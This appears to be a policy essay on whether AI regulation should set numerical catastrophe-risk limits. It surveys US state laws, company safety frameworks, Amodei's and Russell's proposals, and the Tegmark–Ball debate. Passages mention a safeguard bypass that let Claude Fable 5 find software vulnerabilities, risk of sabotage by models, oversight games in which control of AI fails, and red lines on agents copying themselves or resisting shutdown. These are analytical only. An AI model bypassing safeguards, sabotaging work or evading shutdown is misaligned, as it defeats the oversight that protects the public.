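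The code also asks developers to decide in advance what risk they will accept and to leave a safety margin for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people find ways around. Engineers can state a margin on a failure rate as a multiple, such as a factor of ten, but a margin on a capability threshold can't be measured this way, so a regulator would struggle to judge whether it was large enough. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave out the safety margin.

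California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to one, but sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material". Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains their own capability thresholds, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. They may include probabilities in these documents, but the law gives them a reason to be vague. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and "one in a million" is easier to prove wrong than "low".

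New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents. The bill that the state legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final version dropped this ban, which set no numerical limit and would have left a court or regulator to decide what was unreasonable.

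A similar Illinois law adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits are useful for checking whether a company followed its own framework, but the framework itself could be lax. None of the three state laws requires a developer to show that the probability of catastrophe is below a stated figure.

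### What the companies promise

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways, and the leading companies mostly chose capabilities. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its thresholds "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues point out that the thresholds described what a model could do and included no likelihood of harm.

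Companies also have to describe the risk that remains once their safeguards are in place. The wording below comes from three 2025 documents: Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | What triggers extra safeguards | Words for the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
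| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" it |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" | An "acceptable level" |

Anthropic's phrase is a finding about one model, while the other two are standards that a model must meet. A reader can't convert any of them into a probability. OpenAI does give figures for severity, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That damage figure is at least a hundred times California's.

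Anthropic moved somewhat closer to assessing risk directly when it revised its policy in February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports, which assess "the overall level of risk" as well as a model's capabilities, and explain the company's decision to go ahead. Many people had understood earlier versions of the policy as a promise to pause if safeguards fell short, even if competitors kept going. The new policy describes many of its safety plans as "public goals" on which the company will grade itself, and "not hard commitments". Outsiders can therefore see more of the company's reasoning about risk, but they have less assurance about what it will do if the risk is high.

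Companies also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta uses some thresholds to decide when to stop development or release, while Anthropic and OpenAI use them to decide what protection to add. Two companies could therefore find the same ability in their models and make opposite decisions, and neither would have to say how much risk it had accepted.

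### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further than any of these policies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Companies would have to assess the risk whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but that account of the five principles includes no maximum probability.

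Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. This is a good reason not to treat today's estimates as permanent, but it doesn't justify doing without a number. A reactor's risk also depends on how people build and run it, and engineers still calculate that risk.

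The proposal does include a figure for time, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a much stronger model to improve later models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A regulator can easily check whether a company has waited, but to know how much the wait reduced the chance of catastrophe, the regulator would also need an estimate of what safety researchers would achieve in that time.

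In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) supports the power to block models but doubts that officials can use it without making disputed judgements, given the current state of risk assessment. He still prefers government judgement to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products. He also believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, whereas Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the United States might be enough. They may disagree about the danger or about what "very small" means, and the phrase alone isn't enough to tell which.

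Lifland would also rather cap the computation that companies use for AI research than block models with certain capabilities. Inspectors could measure computation more easily than capabilities, but a cap would restrict safe research as well as dangerous research.

Anthropic had published a more detailed plan in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei compared it to the FAA's inspection of aircraft before they enter service. Under Anthropic's framework document (2026), developers would test their models for four categories of risk and publish a summary of the results. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should be able to block models with "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The plan calls for inspections like those in aviation but doesn't include aviation's limit of 1 in a billion, which the FAA doesn't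 apply to software either.

A draft bill from Anthropic that Politico obtained in October would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These amounts match California's definition of a catastrophe. They set the severity of the harm, which is one part of a numerical safety target, but not its probability, since "threaten" could mean a 50% chance or a 1 in a million chance. Most airliners could kill more than 50 people in a crash, but regulators let them fly because crashes are rare.

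### The order on Claude Fable

The American government restricted two frontier models in June 2026 without publishing a risk estimate. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released days earlier. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order to pull its top AI models*). Anthropic said the order forced it to withdraw both models for all users. The government cited national security (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

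Anthropic later said that the alarm came from a report by security researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports this and mentions no estimate of how likely an attack was or how much damage it might do, though officials may have made one privately.

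The bypass was good evidence that a safeguard had failed, but it did not show how many criminals would find the same method or how much more damage they could do with Fable 5 than with other tools. Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reason for it. By 30 June the government had lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 became widely available again, while Mythos 5 returned only for a group of government-approved American organisations.

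Without a published limit or estimate, outsiders can't tell whether the order was too strict or whether lifting it was too lenient. A risk threshold would still have required judgement, and officials facing a possible wave of cyberattacks might reasonably have acted before anyone could finish calculating the risk. ABC News also reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request. An executive order that month created a voluntary system under which officials can examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

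### Are qualitative thresholds a sensible first stage?

The best argument for starting with qualitative thresholds is that regulators can enforce them now. An inspector can check whether a company ran a test, reported an incident or added a safeguard, even if nobody knows the probability of catastrophe. A law that waited for reliable risk estimates might also come after the systems it was meant to control. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now writes most of the leading developers' code.

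Ziosi and colleagues note that numerical scores can also mislead, by hiding uncertainty and making a judgement look more precise than it is. American regulators licensed nuclear reactors under engineering rules for decades before they adopted safety goals, which offers some support for starting without a number. The comparison is weaker for extinction, because nobody could learn from it afterwards. Koessler and colleagues want companies to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm in the meantime, so that later estimates have more evidence behind them.

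Critics of qualitative thresholds can answer that a company accepts some level of risk with every release, whether or not it states a number. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a release that raises the chance of someone acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%. People could debate whether the benefits justify that increase, which they can't do if the company only calls the risk "acceptable", because that word already contains the company's judgement.

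Vague words also make it hard to see how risks add up. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, and his company called the risk of sabotage by one of its models "very low". Both can be true because the first covers all future AI and the second covers one kind of harm from one model. If "very low" meant 1%, 20 such models would carry a combined risk of about 18%, assuming the risks were independent. If it meant 1 in a million, the combined risk would be about 1 in 50,000.

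Governments could require companies to publish their estimates of catastrophe risk, with ranges and reasons, while basing decisions on capability thresholds. This would reveal disagreements without using an unreliable figure as a limit. Companies might still publish figures that were too low, so the evaluators Amodei wants inside each company could publish their own estimates alongside.

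## Whether a target nobody can meet amounts to a ban

Suppose a law forbids releasing any AI system unless its developer shows that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 100 million. If no method can show this for some kind of system, the law in effect bans that kind of system, however safe it may be. No existing test, risk model or proof comes near showing such a figure for a general agent. Critics are therefore right that Russell's rule, if a government adopted it now, would in effect ban the general agents it covered.

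Calling the rule a ban describes its effect but doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Whether people should accept the ban, as premise 4 requires, depends partly on how long it would last and how much it would cover.

### Duration and scope

| | Ends when someone meets a condition | Never ends |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only AI above some level of danger | Russell's limit, applied to AGI | A law against ever building superintelligence |
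| Covers all AI | Russell's limit, applied to every AI product | A law against AI, which neither Russell nor Tegmark wants |

A new kind of AI might one day meet a limit of 1 in 100 million. But Russell told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (January 2026) that the acceptable risk of human extinction would presumably be zero. No evidence can show that a risk is exactly zero, so a rule with that limit would be a permanent ban, and anyone who wants a conditional ban has to set the limit above zero.

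A limit on the chance of extinction could cover all AI without stopping all AI, since the maker of the X-ray tool described earlier could easily meet it. Limits on lesser harms can stop much more. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell asked the US Senate to require proof that AI systems will not cross several red lines, including defaming real people. Nobody can prove that a chatbot will never write something defamatory, so this rule would have removed every chatbot from the market over a harm that is not a catastrophe. Russell's examples in 2024 and 2026 left out defamation but included advising terrorists on biological weapons, and nobody can prove that a general chatbot will never do that either.

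### What the advocates accept

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people have signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

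The statement sets no numerical target. Scientists might agree that a system was controllable well before anyone could put its risk below 1 in 100 million, so the first condition could be easier to meet than Russell's. The second condition, public support, could keep the ban in place even after someone had proved a system safe. In the blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a reader asked whether any technology from fire to mobile phones had ever met both conditions, and called the statement an excuse to stamp on AI "more or less forever". People came to accept most of those technologies, but usually after they had arrived.

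Supporters disagree about whether to call the proposal a ban. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban", and the press also reported it as a ban (Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is typical). Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to the institute's press release (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

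Russell nevertheless accepts that his rule could delay AGI. At a briefing in September 2025, he said that companies could comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe" (The Verge Today). A year later, criticising Amodei's proposal to slow AI down, he argued that a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests, even if that takes more than a year (InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026)). He seems to reserve the word "ban" for rules meant to stop a technology, whereas he wants companies to build it differently. Either kind of rule would have the same effect on a company that had to shut down its research.

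Others openly support a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. Politicians in the United States and Britain had already introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI, Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark summarised this as 95% of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. His figure appears to count everyone who did not choose the status quo, so 64% is the better measure of support for a conditional ban.

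As thezvi reads it, the statement covers only projects that might plausibly produce a superintelligence. Many opponents think such projects are years away, and if they are right, the ban would do them little harm in the meantime. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says progress has sped up sharply since about the summer. If he is right, the ban would soon affect real projects.

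### The Tegmark–Ball debate

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was among the statement's best-known critics. He and Tegmark debated it in late 2025 on Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates. Both published transcripts contain errors. The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, *Superintelligence*, attributes some of Shapira's lines to Ball. Shapira's transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, has Ball opposing the testing of drugs before people take them, when he had said the opposite.

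Ball began by pointing out that a law banning superintelligence must define it. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and was a better lawyer and programmer than anyone alive. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it would not necessarily be dangerous, but a law using most definitions of superintelligence would ban it.

Tegmark replied that the law need not mention superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and require each company to show that its system will not cause them. The regulator would turn away any company that couldn't yet show this. Like drugs, AI systems would fall into classes by danger. A translation program would need little evidence because at worst it could embarrass someone.

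Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system, not the ban in the statement, and Tegmark agreed that he had licensing in mind. For the most powerful systems, licensing and a ban have the same effect. Tegmark said that nobody could yet make a safety case for superintelligence, and that waiting 20 years to do it properly would be "just fine".

#### Proving a negative

Ball objected that regulators don't ask anyone to prove a negative. The FAA asks a manufacturer for positive statements about parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, and about how the company manages risk, rather than proof that its aircraft will never crash. Tegmark answered that companies can handle those details however they like, because the government only wants the overall result, such as the average flight hours between failures.

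Ball's account is closer than Tegmark's to how the FAA uses its limit. Tegmark's other example, one reactor meltdown in 10,000 years, is a benchmark rather than a legal limit. But Ball's claim that "you can't prove a negative" is too sweeping, because engineers do put upper bounds on the chance of bad events. He made a better argument in the same answer, which is that nobody knows which positive statements would establish the safety of a system that people can use for almost anything.

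#### Learning from experience

According to Ball, Americans usually build a technology first, let the courts deal with the harms it causes, and write standards once they have experience. He argued that standards written earlier tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. He expected AI standards to take a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether they might come after superintelligence, Ball said "Maybe".

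Tegmark accepted that this approach had worked for fire and cars. Seat belts and speed limits came after many deaths, and society could absorb those losses while it learned. He argued that the approach becomes a bad strategy once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is unacceptable, which is why nobody is allowed to buy a hydrogen bomb and pay for any damage later.

Ball agreed that lawsuits are no use if everyone is dead, but nobody had shown him a clear path from AI to extinction. In 2024 he had also opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks, because he saw no clear route from the models of the time to a disaster. After OpenAI released o1, a model that could reason through problems step by step, he could trace a path from a model that reasons about biology to an engineered virus, and he supported a narrower bill, SB 53, the following year.

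Tegmark thought it unreasonable to wait for an explanation of how a harm would happen. The makers of thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, could not have explained beforehand how it would cause them. The two men's main disagreement is that Ball wants someone to describe how a harm would happen before the government restricts a technology, while Tegmark wants the company to show that the harm won't happen, even if nobody can describe how it would.

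#### Research, monopoly and capture

Ball also argued that speculation cannot establish whether superintelligence is safe, and that researchers would have to build at least large parts of it in a controlled setting to find out. Under a ban, only an approved group could do this, and that group, perhaps a global cartel of governments, would have a monopoly. He told Scott Alexander online that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". The condition worried him because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was surprised because he had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

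Tegmark never fully answered this. Researchers can learn something from weaker systems, as he and his students did with their oversight games, but they must then extrapolate to stronger ones. A rule that covered only release would allow the research Ball wants, but it would also allow a company to keep a dangerous system in-house.

Ball expected that once a licensing body existed, other groups would use it for their own ends. He would not worry about the results if the nine Supreme Court judges had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. But he thought a panel that included trade unions and considered job losses might block a model that did a lot of good. He also feared that licensing would help a small group hold power without democratic consent. Tegmark acknowledged that people had signed the statement for many reasons, including jobs and religion. He said he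 would be happy to start with one "very light requirement", a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government. This would keep the regulator's job narrow, but nobody can make that case for a powerful general agent.

#### How likely they thought disaster was

Ball was asked for the probability that AI would take over and kill large numbers of people. He said about 0.01%, but later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI remained unregulated. He said his own study found that control failed 92% of the time in the most optimistic scenario, but the published results include a game, Debate, in which it failed only 48% of the time.

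Shapira thought that these probabilities explained most of the disagreement over policy. Yet even Ball's figure of 0.01% would fail Russell's test, because spread over a century it is about 1 in a million a year, 100 times the looser limit. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe extremely unlikely could therefore still be unable to license a system under that rule.

### Did safety rules stop reactor building?

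Ball warned that approval in advance has enormous costs, while Tegmark predicted that the first company to meet a safety standard "gets the big bucks". The history of American reactors is some evidence against both claims.

American utilities ordered dozens of reactors a year in the early 1970s and then almost stopped, several years before the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, so they cannot have caused the collapse in orders. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made long projects expensive. Regulation also contributed, because changes to engineering rules forced builders to redesign plants during construction, especially after Three Mile Island.

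Economists and engineers still argue about how large that part was. Eash-Gates and colleagues, in a 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, attributed more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. They found that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. But some of the supervision may have been meant to satisfy inspectors, so it is hard to separate the effects of regulation from those of poor management.

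Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor is a more recent case and a better test of Tegmark's prediction. Westinghouse calculated a core-damage frequency for it about 250 times lower than the NRC's benchmark. The two AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget. Westinghouse had filed for bankruptcy in 2017 because of its losses on such projects. Meeting the target didn't prevent construction, but it didn't make the company rich either. The case doesn't show what a target nobody can meet would do, because Westinghouse could meet this one by its own calculations.

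### Did drug rules stop invention?

Tegmark said that thalidomide had harmed over 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is about 10,000 worldwide, with very few in the United States, where the drug never went on general sale. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it because she found the manufacturer's evidence of safety inadequate. When she first did so in 1960, she did not know that it caused birth defects. The true history supports Tegmark's argument better than his own version does, because Kelsey could protect people from a harm she had not yet identified by requiring the manufacturer to supply the evidence.

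In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Others replied that the decline had begun earlier, and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless. The requirement didn't stop drug development, and the FDA now approves around 50 new drugs in a typical year.

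The rules affect what companies choose to invent. In a 2015 study of cancer research, Budish, Roin and Williams found that companies run many more trials for late-stage cancers than for early-stage ones or prevention. Trials take longer when patients live longer, leaving less time on the patent. An AI rule might likewise steer companies towards products whose safety they can show quickly. Tegmark would welcome that, since he wants more tools like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and fewer attempts at superintelligence. Ball would point to the inventions lost. He complained that drug trials assume a disease is much the same in everyone, which makes them a poor way to judge treatments designed for one patient. He also complained that the businesses running the trials resist change.

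The drug comparison makes Russell's demand look more ordinary than it is. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, we can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the side effect's rate is below 1 in 1,000. The FDA can weigh a risk of that size against the benefits. If it required companies to show a risk below 1 in 100 million, each trial would need 300 million patients and no new drug would reach the market.

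### Invented numbers

Companies could respond to a strict limit by producing whatever number it requires. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, found that working engineers put it nearer to 1 in 100. Over the whole programme NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

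A developer could meet the target on paper without lying outright. Suppose it honestly estimates a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year by multiplying ten uncertain factors. To reach 1 in 100 million, it must lower the result 100,000-fold, which it can do by cutting each factor to slightly less than a third of its value. Experts' ranges for such factors are often wide enough to make each cut defensible.

The objection that developers can cheat the target conflicts with the charge that it is a ban. If regulators accept a developer's own estimate, the developer can probably produce a low enough figure, and the rule bans nothing. If they require a bound that sceptical outsiders cannot refute, the rule is hard to cheat, but nobody can meet it for a general agent. Critics can fairly make both complaints about a law that doesn't say which kind of evidence it requires.

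### Foreign rivals

A national ban might hand the technology to less careful developers elsewhere. Suppose a domestic company's superintelligence would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and a foreign rival's 20%, and that the domestic company has a 70% chance of finishing first. If only the first system matters, the overall risk is

(0.7 × 5%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 9.5%.

If a ban at home guarantees that the rival finishes first, the risk rises to 20%. But if both systems carry a 20% risk, the ban does not increase the danger, and any delay gives researchers more time. The objection therefore depends on the domestic company being substantially safer, and the company would have to show this with the same kind of evidence it says nobody can provide.

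Ball thought slowing down alone would be a major disadvantage for the United States, though he said losing to China was not his worst fear. Tegmark distinguished a race for useful, controllable AI, which he wants America to win, from a "suicide race" to release something nobody can control. He thought the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build a system that might overthrow it. Part of his evidence was Elon Musk's account of warning Chinese officials about this in 2023, shortly before China announced its first rules on such AI. A government with this fear might restrict its companies, but it might also build the system itself in secret.

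Companies face the same problem with each other. Russell says in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both want to stop but will stop only if everyone else does. This supports a rule that binds all of them, preferably in several countries, much more than it supports having no rule.

### The cost of waiting

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die during a long ban from diseases that AI could have cured. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Russell told Handelsblatt that many of the promised benefits don't require AGI, and gave protein-folding models as his example. Ralston makes the same reply in *Stop!* (2026) and adds self-driving cars as another example.

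The strength of this reply depends on what specialised tools can do. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence could prevent half of these deaths and controllable specialised tools could prevent a third. Waiting 20 years for superintelligence would then mean about 200 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 2.6 percentage points. If the tools could prevent no deaths, the threshold would be about 7.8 points. The earlier cost-benefit models also show that such results depend strongly on their assumptions, but Tegmark, who puts the risk above 90%, would accept the wait in either case.

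### Targets that tighten over time

Governments have previously set requirements that nobody could meet at the time. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut some exhaust pollutants by 90% within about five years, which no car on sale could do. The carmakers won several postponements, but they fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars from 1975 and reached the original limits for two of the main pollutants in the early 1980s. The rule forced them to adopt a new technology, as Russell hopes his would. But they had a promising device to develop, and anyone could measure the exhaust.

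China's experience with chatbots was less encouraging for advocates of strict targets. In a 2023 interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell said some people read China's new rules as a ban on large language models. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. Within months the government replaced this with a duty to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and Chinese companies kept releasing models. A government may well change a rule if it finds its own industry breaking it.

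A regulator could plan for this by starting with a looser limit, such as a catastrophe risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, and tightening it tenfold every two years until it reaches 1 in 100 million after ten years. The total risk permitted over those ten years would be about 0.22%, with nine-tenths of it in the first two. That is over 20,000 times what Russell's limit would allow in the same period, but it might still be far less than the risk people face without a rule. Nobody can yet show that a powerful general agent meets even the 1 in 1,000 limit, so the first stage would need to limit something easier to measure.

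### Limits on warning signs

The obvious candidates are the steps that would come before a catastrophe. The 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests prohibiting systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without permission, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, would let developers show compliance through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This standard is easier to meet than Russell's demand for proof, because a developer could comply without one.

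Suppose an agent completes three million realistic tasks without trying to copy itself. If it can't tell that these are tests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it tries less than once in a million tasks. That result is useful, but it falls far short of showing that the agent is safe. If one attempt in 1,000 led to a loss of control, an agent at that limit would cause one loss of control per billion tasks on average. At a million tasks a day, the chance of at least one loss of control within a year would be about 31%. Russell told the Senate that his red lines were necessary for safety but not sufficient, and a system that met them could still carry a risk this large.

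Ball prefers to control the physical steps that lead to harm. He worked on rules that require companies selling synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. These checks work whichever AI model the customer used, and nobody has to certify it. They do much less against an AI system that seeks power through computers and people.

### Liability and insurance

A government could also let companies release what they like and make them pay for any harm. If they had to buy insurance, the insurer would have to price the risk and would lose money if it charged too little. An insurer is therefore less tempted than a developer to make up a reassuring number.

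This works only for harms that someone can pay for. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $100 million a year. If the insurer's payout stops at $10 billion, its expected cost is only $1 million, so the premium would reflect about 1% of the expected harm. Ball conceded this weakness, giving the example of a pandemic that would do $100 trillion of damage and bankrupt OpenAI without compensating most of the victims. American reactor operators have the same gap, because federal law limits their liability beyond their insurance and a shared industry fund of around $16 billion.

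The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies extra for accidents that could have been far worse. If an AI system caused $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion, a court could add $10 billion to the damages. This would give companies a reason to prevent disasters that would leave nobody alive to sue. But the court would have to estimate the chance of the larger disaster, and an estimate of 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000 would cut the extra charge to $10 million.
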